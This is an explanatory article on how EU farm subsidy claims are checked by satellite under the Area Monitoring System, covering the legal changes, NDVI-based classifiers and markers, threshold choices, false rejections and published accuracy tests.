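# Satellite checks on EU farm subsidies: errors, appeals and human review

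## How EU farm payments are checked and how satellites came in

The Common Agricultural Policy (CAP), the European Union's system of farm support, tops up farmers' incomes, finances measures on agricultural markets and contributes to rural development. Payments based on land area make up almost 80% of EU funding for agriculture and rural development, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Greater use of new imaging technologies needed in agri-monitoring, say EU Auditors* (2020). Every year, authorities therefore have to establish for millions of fields that the land is farmland and that the farmer used it as claimed. For decades, officials checked a sample of farms. Since 2023, EU countries have had to run a system that checks every claim, using software that analyses satellite data on each declared field.

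When the software assesses a field incorrectly, the farmer can lose money. An official may review the result, but the review is a formality unless the official has the information and time to reach a different conclusion and the authority to act on it.

### Who pays, and what a farmer declares

Two EU funds supply the money. The European Agricultural Guarantee Fund covers direct payments to farmers and market measures, and the European Agricultural Fund for Rural Development pays the EU's share of rural schemes. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2116* (2021), the main law on CAP finance and control, national or regional paying agencies check claims and pay farmers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, does not handle individual claims. Member states must also prevent fraud, impose penalties and recover money that farmers should not have received.

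Farmers claim once a year on a digital map, under detailed rules set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022). For each scheme, farmers outline the exact area they want payment for and, where relevant, name the crop, say whether the land is organic, and mark landscape features that the rules protect or reward. The basic unit is the parcel, which is a field or part of a field. A farmer's whole claim for the year is called a file and may cover many parcels.

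The form comes partly filled in with the areas the farmer declared the year before and the area the agency accepted for payment that year. The farmer can change any of this and is responsible for the claim, even in countries where the agency generates it automatically from its own databases.

### The register, the cross-checks and the 5% sample

Each member state runs an integrated administration and control system, which includes a register of land parcels. The register is a digital map built from aerial or satellite images, at least as accurate as a paper map at a scale of 1:5,000. It identifies each parcel and records how much of it is eligible for payment. Agencies check each claim against the register and against other farmers' claims. This catches a farmer who claims ten hectares of a parcel with nine eligible ones, or two neighbours who claim the same strip. These comparisons cannot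 show whether land claimed as meadow was actually meadow that summer, or whether the farmer mowed it.

Agencies made around 900,000 on-the-spot checks a year, covering only about 5% of applicants, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Auditors look at new imaging technologies for monitoring the CAP* (2019). Under the rules as amended by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/746* (2018), agencies selected between 1% and 1.25% of claimants in the main schemes at random and chose the rest of the sample by risk analysis. On each farm, the inspector could limit the check to a random half of the declared parcels. If the inspector found a fault in that half, the agency had to check all the parcels or extrapolate from those already checked.

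"On-the-spot" checks did not always bring an inspector to the farm. From the 1990s officials also read satellite and aerial images. This method, called remote sensing, became the usual one, and the Irish Farmers Journal reported that it accounted for 80% of the 900,000 checks. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, issued technical guidance for the 2020 checks, with headings that follow the order of work. The official first interprets the image of a parcel and assigns a diagnosis code. Rapid field visits come next, with drone pictures or geotagged photos (photos that record where and when they were taken) as alternatives. The official then reaches a finding for each group of schemes and finally for the whole file.

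A person examined the image and made the judgement, and until 2018 the rules required a field inspection whenever the image was inconclusive. The images were very sharp, but as the European Court of Auditors pointed out, before 2017 they were not available often enough for officials to verify what happened on the land through the year. One good image from June shows a boundary and probably a crop, but not whether the farmer cut the grass in July or left the soil covered in December.

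### The 2018 rule

The Sentinel satellites changed that. They belong to Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, and their images are free to use. Phil Hogan, then the European Commissioner for Agriculture, shocked an Irish farmers' meeting by saying that "the satellite passes your land three times a week", the Irish Farmers Journal reported. The European Space Agency had spent about a year working with the Commission on Sen4CAP, a project to demonstrate what the data could do for farm policy, according to ESA's *Sentinels modernise Europe's agricultural policy*.

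The Commission changed the law in May 2018. Where an image left doubt, an agency could now use geotagged photos, drone pictures or documents from the farmer before sending anyone out. The larger change was a new Article 40a, which allowed agencies to replace the 5% sample with "checks by monitoring" for the schemes they chose.

An agency that took up the option had to regularly observe and assess every payment condition that Sentinel or equivalent data could show. It had to do this for all the farmers concerned, over a period long enough to reach a conclusion. For conditions the data could not show, it still had to check 5% of the farmers subject to them. It also had to tell farmers that it was using the method and set up a channel for sending them warnings and asking for evidence.

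In its reasons for the rule, the European Commission described automated processing of the data for everyone, with follow-up for cases where the processing "leads to inconclusive results". The article provides for follow-up "where necessary", with a field visit only if the other evidence, including anything the farmer sends, is inconclusive. People used to make the first judgement on a small sample, but now they mainly resolve cases that the software marks as uncertain. Those cases may not include a parcel that the software misclassifies with high confidence.

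For the first two years, agencies could limit the method to certain areas, provided they chose the areas by objective criteria and covered a larger area in the second year. An Italian agency began in May 2018 with a single province, Foggia in Puglia. The European Court of Auditors counted 15 paying agencies in Belgium, Denmark, Italy, Malta and Spain that used checks by monitoring for some of their schemes in 2019, and 13 more in another eight countries that planned to start in 2020.

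The European Court of Auditors saw a chance to cut the cost of controls while checking more farmers. The Commission's announcement, carried by the farming site 3tres3 as *Modernising the CAP* (2018), emphasised that farmers would spend much less time in the field with inspectors and do less paperwork. Hogan spoke of "removing the climate of fear", as quoted in the Irish Farmers Journal's *Eye in the sky authorised to replace on-farm checks*, and expected the inspection rate to fall from 5% to 1%. Because satellites would monitor fields all season, an agency could warn a farmer in time to fix a problem, whereas inspectors under the old system usually just recorded the breaches they found.

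The promised reduction in field visits is smaller than it sounds. If four in five checks already used remote sensing, only about 180,000 of the 900,000 relied on a field inspection from the start, so the reduction can come only from those and from any visits that followed unclear images. The change in coverage is much larger. Checking all claimants instead of 5% multiplies the number of people under check by twenty, and even a fairly accurate system will then produce many mistaken findings about people who would not have been checked before.

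### The compulsory system from 2023

Monitoring, previously optional, became mandatory under the CAP that began in 2023. The European Union defines the Area Monitoring System (AMS) as a procedure for the "regular and systematic observation, tracking and assessment" of what farmers do on their land, using Sentinel data or other data of at least equivalent value. This wording is nearly the same as in 2018 and does not name any technique. However, the European Commission's implementing rules give priority to automated analysis and allow other kinds of data only if they can be processed automatically.

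Member states had to have the area monitoring system (AMS) running from 1 January 2023. Those with technical difficulties could start with a limited number of schemes, provided these included the basic income payment and the payments for areas with natural handicaps, and had until 1 January 2024 to complete the work. The AMS covers every claim under every area-based scheme in the control system, a wider scope than that of checks by monitoring. For every scheme, it must detect ineligible land (because there is a permanent structure on it, for instance), land in a use that the rules exclude, and land that has changed between arable, permanent crops and permanent grassland.

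It also covers the conditions that are "monitorable", which in the original rules meant those that Sentinel data can show. In Ireland, the agriculture department planned to draw satellite data on all 1.1 million land parcels in the state every three to five days, as the Irish Farmers Journal reported in *All farms to face continuous satellite monitoring in next CAP*. It would then grade each parcel green if it complied, red if it did not, and yellow if the system could not judge it.

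The implementing rules require member states to use the AMS "at least for the purpose of annual performance reporting", which means counting the hectares on which each scheme achieved what it paid for. Hectares that still fail a condition when the deadline for corrections passes are left out of the count. The rules also require agencies to tell farmers about failures so that they can change their claims, which means the AMS affects payments too.

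Since 2024 the EU has scaled back the system several times, starting with geotagged photos. The 2022 rules relied on these photos to check conditions that satellites cannot see. Such conditions would become monitorable from 2025, and by the start of 2027 the AMS would have to cover at least 70% of the schemes with conditions that only photos can prove. A farmer who sent no photo would automatically fail the condition. After the farmers' protests of 2024, the Commission proposed to leave the use of photos up to each member state. National representatives backed this on 11 July 2024, as Agence Europe reported in *Aid controls, EU simplifies rules on geo-tagged photos*.

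A larger package followed in December 2025, in an amendment to the main regulation. On-the-spot checks may now take place remotely, and member states may skip them for scheme conditions that the AMS monitors. Once an agency has selected a farmer for an inspection, it should, as far as possible, leave that farmer out of further samples for the rest of the year. Farms with up to 10 hectares of eligible land are now exempt from checks and penalties under conditionality, the basic environmental, health and welfare rules attached to the payments. Larger farms are still subject to on-the-spot conditionality checks, covering at least 1% of beneficiaries a year.

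The amendment also changed the test that member states must run on their own systems. They used to assess the quality of the parcel register, the claim form and the AMS separately each year. Now they carry out one combined quality assessment and send the report to the Commission by 15 February. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/148* (2026) adjusted the detailed rules to match. It also removed pesticide use from what farmers declare on the map, since they already have to record it elsewhere. A related Commission act limits the assessment to monitorable conditions, because the assessment itself was causing farm visits, which the Commission wanted to reduce. This is a relief for farmers, but it also means fewer field visits that could show where the software went wrong.

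### When a farmer may correct a claim

The main thing farmers got in exchange for constant observation was the right to correct their claims. Suppose a farmer claims €1,000 for land that does not qualify, under a system that inspects one farm in twenty. If being caught meant only losing the €1,000, false claims would bring in €950 on average, and it would take a fine of €19,000 to deter a farmer who considered only the money. Sampling therefore depends on penalties. If the agency checks every claim, refusing the payment is enough, provided the checks catch what they look for. The European Commission drew this conclusion in its 2022 rules. It reasoned that with all beneficiaries covered, "the deterrent effect of sanctions is not necessary", and that farmers should be able to amend their claims until late in the season.

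For schemes under the AMS, a farmer may change or withdraw all or part of a claim until a deadline that the member state sets, which must be at least 15 calendar days before the first payment or advance. The right ends earlier if the farmer is notified of an on-the-spot check. If an agency learns by other means that the farmer has breached a condition the AMS cannot monitor, the farmer can no longer amend that part of the claim. The Commission settled in 2018 that a satellite warning does not count as notice of an on-the-spot check. Otherwise, the first warning would have ended the farmer's right to amend the claim, although warnings were meant to help farmers make such changes.

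Agencies must also tell farmers about hectares that fail a condition, so that farmers can amend their claims or send in further evidence. Agencies may make the correction themselves, but they must then tell the farmer and allow an objection. They do not have to tell farmers about yellow parcels. This is a step back from the later form of the 2018 scheme, which survives in British law as *Checks by monitoring*. That version required agencies to share provisional results for each parcel early enough for the farmer to fix the problem before the agency reached a conclusion.

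An agency may write to a farmer that its data show no mowing on one of her meadows. If she has not mowed and the scheme still allows it, she can mow then. If it is too late, she can withdraw the meadow from her claim, losing the payment for it but paying no penalty. If she did mow, she can send a photo, or she may decide that disputing the finding over one small meadow is not worth the effort and withdraw it anyway. The records then show the software's mistake as a voluntary correction by the farmer. The rules do not prevent this, which is a reason to be careful with error figures based on the number of farmers who objected.

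The main regulation also gives farmers some general protections outside the AMS procedure. Member states may accept corrections made in good faith if they arrive before the farmer hears of an on-the-spot check or before the agency decides on the claim. They may not penalise a farmer who was not at fault, or who could not reasonably have noticed that the authority had made the error. Farmers also keep their payment in cases of force majeure, such as a severe natural disaster. Breaches of conditionality have a separate penalty scale. As a rule, the farmer's total payments are cut by 3%, by 10% if the breach persists or recurs within three years, and by at least 15% if it was intentional. A member state may set the cut below 3% if the AMS detected the breach.

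### Wrong rejections, wrong acceptances and wrong payments

People arguing about these checks often confuse three measures of error. A false rejection is a compliant parcel that the system or an official judges non-compliant. A false acceptance is a non-compliant parcel that passes. The payment error rate is the auditors' estimate of the share of agencies' spending that broke the rules, and it does not measure the accuracy of the classifier.

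In a hypothetical example that leaves out yellow parcels, 900 of 1,000 parcels are compliant and 100 are not. Each parcel is worth €200 to the farmer. The system wrongly rejects 18 of the compliant parcels and wrongly accepts 20 of the non-compliant ones, and the agency follows the system's result in every case.

| | Judged compliant and paid | Judged non-compliant and refused |
|---|---|---|
| 900 compliant parcels | 882 | 18 (false rejections) |
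| 100 non-compliant parcels | 20 (false acceptances) | 80 |

The agency pays for 902 parcels, 20 of which breach the rules, so the payment error rate is 2.2%. Hogan gave the same figure for the EU as a whole when he explained why inspections could fall. The agency wrongly refuses only 2% of compliant parcels, but these make up 18 of its 98 refusals, almost one in five. If each of those parcels belongs to a different farmer, the 18 farmers lose €3,600 in total.

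None of that money appears in the payment error rate, because the agency never spent it. If an official reviewed all the refusals and reversed the 18 wrong ones, the rate would still round to 2.2%. The rate therefore gives the agency good reason to look for false acceptances but no reason to look for false rejections.

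## How a satellite record becomes a green, yellow or red parcel

The AMS software uses a handful of curves per parcel, each tracing one measurement through the season, whereas an official reading an aerial photograph looks at the field. The software infers a crop or farming activity from the shape of the curves, compares the result with the farmer's claim and gives the parcel a colour.

### From images to one curve per parcel

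Two Copernicus missions supply most of the data. Sentinel-2 records reflected sunlight in 13 wavelength bands, with pixels as small as 10 by 10 metres. Sentinel-1 uses radar, sending out radio waves and recording what the ground scatters back. Each passes over a given field every few days. Cloud hides the ground from Sentinel-2 but not from Sentinel-1, which makes radar valuable in northern and mountainous regions. However, radar data are harder to process and have a resolution of only 30 metres, according to EuroGeographics' *Use of Sentinel images for the new CAP monitoring system* (2023), a talk based mainly on a project with nine paying agencies.

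Before optical images are used, software corrects them for the effect of the atmosphere and masks out pixels that contain cloud or cloud shadow. If the mask misses a cloud, the vegetation reading for the field beneath it drops, which can resemble a harvest. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which pays Dutch farmers, sought a contractor for this work through TenderNed, the government's procurement site. Its requirements, set out in *Annex 1*, included a mask with four classes (clear, haze, cloud and shadow) and processed images within 48 hours of acquisition.

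The most common measurement is the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI). Living leaves absorb red light, which they use for photosynthesis, and reflect much of the near-infrared light that reaches them. The index compares the two:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Take a wheat field in May that reflects 40% of near-infrared light and 4% of red light. Its NDVI is (0.40 − 0.04) / (0.40 + 0.04), or 0.82. After ploughing, the same field might reflect 26% and 20%, which gives 0.06 / 0.46, or 0.13. In a worked example for the first monitoring schemes, Devos, Lemoine and colleagues (2018), in *Second discussion document on the introduction of monitoring to substitute OTSC*, treated values below 0.2 as bare soil and values above 0.5 as a growing crop. (OTSC stands for on-the-spot checks.)

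The software averages the index over all the clear pixels in a parcel to get one value per date. The Joint Research Centre's *System architecture* presents this step as a way to handle the volume of data. Averaging also hides variation within the parcel, so a bare corner and a lush centre produce a single middling value. For this reason, Devos and colleagues also calculated how much the pixels within a parcel differed from one another.

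Pixels on the edge of a parcel often contain part of a hedge, a ditch or the neighbour's maize. The Dutch specification therefore requires the contractor to move each parcel's boundary inwards by 5 to 10 metres. Devos and colleagues found that the curve for a parcel's core had higher peaks and lower troughs than the curve for the whole parcel, which makes crops easier to tell apart.

The outline on the farmer's claim may also differ from the field as the farmer works it. The Joint Research Centre's *FOI Assessment* uses the term "feature of interest" for the field that physically exists, which usually matches the declared parcel. The software can merge three adjoining strips of wheat that a farmer declared separately into one feature, or split a parcel that turns out to contain two crops.

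The result is a curve with a recognisable shape. Philippe Loudjani of the Joint Research Centre presented one for a parcel of wheat in *Monitoring of Agricultural land in practice, concepts, solution, and relevance for LULUCF* (2025). It tracks the parcel's NDVI through growth and ripening to a harvested field on 26 June and bare soil on 6 July.

### Naming the crop

Agencies interpret such curves with a trained classifier that identifies the crop and fixed rules that detect events such as mowing or ploughing.

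The Dutch classifier is a random forest, according to the *Crop classification* entry in the Algorithm Register, the government's public list of algorithms. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the training data. Each tree puts a parcel through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether NDVI was above 0.6 in mid-May and whether it had fallen below 0.3 by late July, and ends at a crop. The share of trees that end at the same crop can serve as a score, so if 83 of 100 trees end at maize, maize gets 0.83. The Dutch agency requires a probability between 0 and 1 for every parcel, along with the date of the last optical image used to calculate it.

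The agency trains its models on the farmers' own declarations, with a separate model for each agronomic zone because soil and climate shift the curves. It leaves out any crop group with fewer than 30 declarations in the zone. Training on declarations works as long as most farmers declare the right crop, and EuroGeographics considered errors and fraud rare enough for the method to cope with them. The method is weakest when many farmers in a zone make the same mistake, because the model would learn it as normal.

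Before training, the software removes outliers, meaning parcels whose curves differ from those of other parcels with the same declared crop. Some outliers have the wrong crop declared, but others may be wheat that a farmer sowed late or that hail flattened. The model therefore learns what a typical wheat field looks like, and will probably give an unusual but correctly declared field a low score for its own crop.

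The model has too few examples of rare crops and, as EuroGeographics pointed out, no examples of forbidden practices, because no farmer declares them. Remote sensing also struggles to separate close relatives across a whole country, such as winter wheat and winter barley, whose curves are very similar. Separating these two on a single farm is easier, because barley ripens sooner and farmers harvest it about two weeks earlier. In 2018 the method could not identify durum wheat, and Devos and colleagues suggested that agencies ask the farmer for proof.

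The same group urged caution about placing machine learning at the front of the process. They wanted agencies to run such models on past seasons to learn when each crop typically greens up and dies back, then turn the results into simple rules that an official could explain to a farmer. The Dutch system, which has run since 2023, uses a trained model to identify the crop and fixed rules to detect most of the events.

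### Detecting what the farmer did

A rule of this kind, together with the observation it produces, is called a marker. The rule specifies a measurement, a period and a condition. For ploughing before winter wheat, it might require NDVI to fall below 0.2 at some point between August and March.

The Dutch mowing marker, described in the Algorithm Register's *Cutting algorithm*, requires NDVI to decline and then recover, since cut grass grows back. The agency also told its contractor to discard events that seem unrealistic: any mowing that starts before 15 March, any that lasts longer than 30 days, and more than five in a season. There are two harvest markers. The first, described in the register's *Harvesting algorithm*, requires strong NDVI growth followed by a steep fall without a quick recovery. The second uses radar coherence, a measure of how alike two successive radar images of the same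 spot are. Growing plants keep changing, which keeps coherence low, while stubble and bare soil change little between passes, so clear peaks in coherence may indicate a harvest.

The technical description in the Algorithm Register's entry for ploughing, *Shift algorithm*, is a copy of the text about mowing, so the register does not show how the agency detects ploughing.

The marker for green cover, which farmers may have to keep on their land in winter, has the most detailed description. Under the rule in the Algorithm Register's *Green cover algorithm*, the software smooths the NDVI curve to remove jitter and counts a parcel as green while the smoothed value is above 0.2. It then gives each green period a reliability score, which starts at 0.5 if the average of the raw measurements is also above 0.2 and at 0.25 otherwise. The score rises with the distance above the threshold.

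That score is calculated from how green the parcel was. Nobody derived it by comparing markers with fields, so a value of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such parcels really had plants on them. The score also applies only to green periods that the rule has found. If the rule finds none, there is no score, even though that result can cost the farmer money.

A prototype by Devos and colleagues shows how markers combine to check a farm without a visit. They treated three adjoining parcels from a real claim as a farm of 21.91 hectares. The farmer had declared two parcels of winter wheat, one of them to be followed by a green cover crop, and one of winter barley. The curves showed the same harvest date on all three parcels, so the barley was probably wheat. Pixels in the largest parcel began to diverge in December, which meant that part of it was used differently. New outlines from the images gave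 fields of roughly 9, 5 and 7 hectares instead of the declared 2.92, 15.98 and 3.01. With these areas, and a winter crop growing on part of the land, the farm could still have met the rules on crop diversity and ecological areas. But the farmer had not ploughed that crop in by 15 April, as the rules required, so the farm failed both conditions.

The prototype's automated check, which took 0.015 seconds for all three parcels, did not confirm a harvest on the supposed barley parcel, although the researchers had found one in the same curve. The rule required NDVI to drop by 0.5 between early June and mid-July, and the measured drop was 0.43. The researchers noted that an agency could classify a parcel that narrowly misses a threshold as yellow, and that a missing marker does not by itself prove a breach.

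### Comparing the curve with the claim

The claim determines which markers the software looks for. If a farmer declares hay meadow, it looks for vegetation all year with a drop after each cut. For maize, it looks for bare soil in spring, rapid growth and then removal of the crop. The agency translates the conditions of each scheme into markers, and the software evaluates each scheme separately, so one parcel can be green for basic income support and red for an eco-scheme.

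Schemes differ in how much evidence they need. For a basic payment, one sign of farming may be enough, such as a single cut on permanent grassland. A payment tied to a particular crop needs every marker that distinguishes that crop from the alternatives. Devos and colleagues divided the rules into three groups. Some confirm compliance and turn the parcel green. Others detect something that should not be there, such as bare soil in protected grassland, and turn it red. The third group detects signs that the claim may be wrong, such as a parcel that visibly contains two crops, and sends the case for follow-up.

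The remaining parcels are yellow. A parcel may have too few clear images, or its score may fall between the thresholds the agency accepts as proof of compliance and proof of a breach. The European Commission's implementing rules allow agencies to reduce the number of such cases by using other data, such as geotagged photos, to check parcels that Sentinel data leave unresolved.

Agencies have set different rules for assigning the colours. Sinergise's *Traffic Light System Examples* describes a decision tree for arable land in Slovenia that combines seven markers, including average NDVI, bare soil, crop group and mowing. Every branch ended in green or yellow, and the system did not assign red automatically at that stage. In the Netherlands, the contractor delivers only markers and scores, and the agency converts them into colours, including red.

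In easy conditions the system confirms nearly all parcels. In Loudjani's example of 1,900 parcels declared as maize or grassland, it could not decide on 20 and rejected 2. But maize and grass are very different crops, and the example comes from a presentation meant to explain the method, so it is a poor guide to results for winter cover or mixed cropping. Tests against field visits, covered in the next section, give a better idea.

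### What the curves miss

Parcel size is the most obvious limit. In a pilot in Cyprus, BEYOND (2023), an Earth observation centre, worked with parcels that averaged about 0.2 hectares, or 20 Sentinel-2 pixels. If such a parcel measures 40 by 50 metres, trimming 5 metres from each side leaves 12 pixels at best, and trimming 10 metres leaves 6. Definitions of "too small" differ. EuroGeographics found that some countries applied the label only to parcels below one pixel, while the Sen4CAP project set the minimum at three pixels and a Joint Research Centre study set it at eight. A parcel with 6 pixels could therefore be monitored under the first two definitions but not the third.

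Narrow parcels are harder to assess by satellite than their area suggests. A strip 20 metres wide and a kilometre long covers 2 hectares, but trimming 10 metres from each side leaves nothing. Commercial satellites with smaller pixels help, but their images cost money. EuroGeographics added that agencies would also have to show farmers those images for them to understand the result.

Cloud causes the most trouble with short events such as mowing, because grass may recover within weeks. If a farmer mows on 2 June and the only clear images date from 30 May and 25 June, the curve may contain no dip for the marker to detect. Ploughing or harvesting a cereal leaves a longer-lasting trace. One version of the Dutch green cover marker fills gaps by drawing a straight line between observations, which can produce artefacts, according to the Algorithm Register.

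A parcel's average NDVI can be misleading when the parcel contains more than one crop. In July, half a parcel may be wheat stubble with an NDVI of 0.15 and the other half maize at 0.80. The average is about 0.48, which fits neither crop. The spread between pixels reveals the mix. Devos and colleagues required the average to be more than five times the standard deviation, and here the ratio is about 1.5. The Dutch agency uses a model trained on examples of uniform and mixed parcels, which takes in images from April to August, according to the Algorithm Register's *Homogeneity algorithm*. Such checks can show that a parcel is mixed, but a farmer who grows strips of several vegetables on purpose will also fail them.

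Grazing is harder to detect than mowing. A mower removes most of the grass from a field in a day, and the mowing marker detects the resulting fall and recovery in NDVI. Cattle that graze a meadow all summer keep the grass short, so the NDVI curve stays nearly flat. The Dutch agency's solution was to accept even-looking grassland as evidence of use where the software detects no mowing. This may fail on wet or rocky pastures, where animals leave some patches ungrazed.

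Permanent grassland and orchards have a related problem. A year's work there may leave no notable trace, and neglect becomes visible only as shrubs spread over several years. The software then has to rely on the absence of warning signs, so farmers have little positive proof that they did the work.

The mismatch between the measurement and the rule is clearest with dead plants. A cover crop protects the soil whether it is alive or dead, but NDVI responds to living leaves. If a farmer sows mustard in August and frost kills it in December, the brown stems still cover the ground. They might reflect 33% of near-infrared light and 25% of red, for an NDVI of 0.14, which is below the Dutch threshold of 0.2 and about the same as the ploughed field earlier. Devos and colleagues listed the plant senescence reflectance index, which measures dry vegetation, and certain radar signals as other options.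 The Dutch green cover rule uses NDVI alone, a choice that matters in the re-review of 2026. Clear weather would not correct this error, and a reviewer could not detect it from a high score.

Some conditions cannot be checked with Sentinel data. Loudjani mentioned herbicide bans and the number of plant species in a meadow, and proposed using geotagged photos or drones to check them.

### Why a red parcel may well be compliant

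The guidance for the first monitoring schemes set error targets. No more than 5% of correct claims should end up red, and at the start 10% to 20% of incorrect ones could end up green. The 5% is a share of correct claims, whereas the share of red verdicts that are wrong also depends on how many farmers break the rule. The target therefore does not support the conclusion Devos and colleagues drew from it, that fewer than 1 in 20 "non-compliant farmers should have a cause to appeal".

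In a hypothetical example with the same error rates, an agency checks 100,000 parcels with a system that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant parcels.

| | 5% of parcels break the rule | 20% of parcels break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant parcels | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Correctly red | 4,500 | 18,000 |
| Compliant parcels | 95,000 | 80,000 |
| Wrongly red | 4,750 | 4,000 |
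| Share of red parcels that are compliant | 51% | 18% |

In the first column, a red parcel is slightly more likely to be compliant than in breach. The system performs no worse than in the second column, but compliant parcels are so numerous that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the breaches it catches, even though it catches nearly all of them. When 5% of parcels break the rule, keeping wrong red verdicts below 1 in 20 would require the system to flag no more than about 0.25% of compliant parcels, which is one-twentieth of the target rate.

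Successful warnings make red parcels less reliable. EuroGeographics described the system's purpose as making red lights disappear. If the warnings succeed and only 1% of parcels still break the rule, the same system produces 900 correct red parcels and 4,950 wrong ones, so nearly 85% of its red parcels are wrong. An official who learned to trust red parcels in a year with many violations would have good reason to distrust them in a year with few, even though they look the same on the screen.

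The chance of an error also rises with the number of parcels a farmer declares. A fully compliant farmer with 20 parcels, each with a 5% risk of being wrongly marked red, has a 64% chance of at least one wrong red parcel if the errors are independent. Errors on one farm seldom are, because its parcels share weather, soil and farming habits. This lowers the chance of at least one error, but affected farmers are likely to have several wrong parcels at once.

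### Moving the threshold

An agency can change the balance of green, yellow and red parcels without changing the satellite data, because it decides which scores count as conclusive. In the Netherlands, the contractor must recommend a threshold for each marker, explain it in a technical note and discuss it with the agency at least a week before delivering results. EuroGeographics reported that paying agencies communicated very little about these choices, and suspected that the agencies found them difficult and "a bit arbitrary".

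Suppose the system in the first column scores each parcel from 0 to 1 for how likely a breach is. The scores below are invented, but they match the earlier totals when the agency marks parcels scoring 0.5 or more as red.

| Setting | Red parcels (of which compliant) | Yellow parcels | Green parcels (of which in breach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red from 0.5, no yellow | 9,250 (4,750) | 0 | 90,750 (500) |
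| Red from 0.9, no yellow | 3,300 (300) | 0 | 96,700 (2,000) |
| Red from 0.9, yellow from 0.5 | 3,300 (300) | 5,950 | 90,750 (500) |
| Red from 0.9, yellow from 0.2 | 3,300 (300) | 16,000 | 80,700 (150) |

Raising the threshold for red from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces false rejections from 4,750 to 300 but lets four times as many breaches through. Marking parcels between 0.5 and 0.9 yellow avoids this, but gives officials 5,950 uncertain parcels to resolve. If they also check every red parcel, the total is 9,250, the same as if they checked every red parcel with the threshold at 0.5. However, most of the honest farmers are now marked as uncertain instead of as suspected rule-breakers, which may well affect how an official approaches them.

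Widening the yellow band further finds far fewer breaches per parcel checked. If yellow starts at 0.2, officials receive another 10,050 parcels, of which 350 are breaches, or about one in 29. At ten minutes per parcel, the wider band raises the total from about 1,540 hours to about 3,220, roughly the work of one more full-time official for a year. An agency without the staff for this has to narrow the band or spend less time on each case. The 2018 guidance also let agencies treat an unresolved parcel as green if less than €50 was at stake for the farmer.

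No single threshold suits every scheme, even when the schemes use the same marker. The TenderNed specification illustrates this with two rules about mowing. One requires at least one cut between January and October, and the other forbids mowing during a resting period. The specification calls a false rejection the "angry farmer" error and a false acceptance the "happy farmer" error. If the agency accepts weaker evidence of mowing, it tells fewer farmers under the first rule that they failed to mow, but wrongly tells more farmers under the second that they mowed. An agency therefore has to set the threshold separately for each scheme, and an official who reviews a mowing score needs to know which rule it is being used to check.

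## How often the classification is wrong

Most published error rates for satellite checks come from researchers who run crop classifiers and mowing detectors on fields whose use they believe they know. These trials rarely test the system an agency uses. Member states test their own AMS every year and report to the Commission, but no country's results appear to be public, so outsiders have to judge the AMS largely by how similar software performs.

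### A crop map tested in Ferrara and Burgundy

*Integrating Farmer Declarations with Satellite-Derived Crops Classifications*, by Assouline, Loudjani and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, provides some of the most detailed recent figures. It compares farmers' claims with a Copernicus map that assigns a crop to each 10-metre pixel. The map is not a paying agency's AMS, but its makers face the same problems of similar crops and small fields. The researchers loaded more than 600,000 parcels into their comparison tool, using claims from 2021 to 2023, but the accuracy figures come from two small areas of the map.

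| | Ferrara, Italy | Central Burgundy, France |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 304 | 292 |
| Pixels | 38,968 | 160,972 |
| Pixels on which map and claim agree | 77% | 90.7% |
| Crops with high agreement | Rapeseed 99.9%, maize 99% | Sunflower 99%, barley 98% |
| Crops with low agreement | Soybeans 50.9% | Dry pulses 47.5%, soybeans 70.7% |

The paper's conclusion gives an overall accuracy of 92–94%, which neither window reaches.

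Soybeans account for half of the 8,977 errors in the Ferrara window. Farmers had declared soybeans on 9,194 pixels, or 24% of the total, and the map showed another crop on about 4,500 of these. Without soybeans, agreement would have been 85%.

The map showed rapeseed on every pixel of one soybean field, which covered 1,245 pixels, or about 12 hectares. If that field lay inside the window, it alone produced 14% of the errors, so a single field can substantially change the error rate in a sample of 304 parcels. The mix-up is odd because rapeseed usually flowers in spring, around when farmers sow soybeans. The farmer may have changed plans, or the researchers may have matched an Italian crop code to the wrong map category.

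Parcel size probably explains part of the gap between the regions. The average parcel was about 1.3 hectares in the Ferrara window and 5.5 hectares in Burgundy. If the parcels were square, about a third of the Ferrara pixels would lie along an edge, compared with a sixth in Burgundy. Assouline and colleagues also mentioned crop diversity and declaration practices as possible reasons.

Measuring accuracy by counting pixels gives large fields more weight. An error on one 20-hectare field counts as much as errors on a hundred 0.2-hectare fields, although the small fields may belong to a hundred farmers. Counting parcels can give a different result. In Burgundy, the map's main crop matched the claim on 41 of 50 soybean parcels, or 82%, while only 70.7% of soybean pixels matched.

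The researchers then drew a typical NDVI curve from the 41 matching parcels and compared some of the non-matching parcels with it. One large parcel followed the soybean curve until July and then diverged towards maize, and the map showed maize on 97.9% of its pixels. They considered this a strong candidate for a farmer's error. The map showed only dry pulses on another parcel and the fields around it. They also suggested inspecting this parcel, although the map missed more than half of the pixels that farmers had declared as dry pulses.

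The map was clearly wrong on a 0.1-hectare parcel beside a large potato field, where it showed potatoes on every pixel. A fourth parcel had no dominant crop and an unexplained rise in NDVI in September, and the researchers left it to expert judgement.

The tiny parcel scored 100%, higher than the 97.9% for the parcel where the farmer had probably made an error. An official who saw only the crop name and the percentage would have had more reason to believe the wrong result. With each parcel's size, neighbours and curve over the season, the official could have told the two cases apart. Assouline and colleagues suggested flagging parcels below 0.5 hectares as potentially unreliable for automated checks. The average parcel in the Cypriot pilot was smaller than that.

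### Rare crops and the average

Trials often report recall and precision for each crop, as well as an overall score. For oats, recall is the share of actual oat fields that the software labels as oats, and precision is the share of fields labelled as oats that really are oats. Low recall is a problem for honest oat growers because the software's label will often contradict their correct declaration.

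Errors on rare crops barely affect overall accuracy. *The role of spatial context and multitask learning* (2026), a study of recognising organic farming from Sentinel-2 data, lists 5,902 hectares of winter wheat in its test region and 290 hectares of spring oats, or 0.4% of the total. A classifier that got every spring oat field wrong would lose only 0.4 percentage points of overall accuracy by area.

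Those errors would also affect some farmers more than others. About 41% of the oat area in the test region was organic, compared with 7% of the winter wheat and 2.5% of the maize. In such a region, a system that classifies common crops well and rare ones badly would misclassify organic farmers' crops more often, even if nobody designed it to treat them differently.

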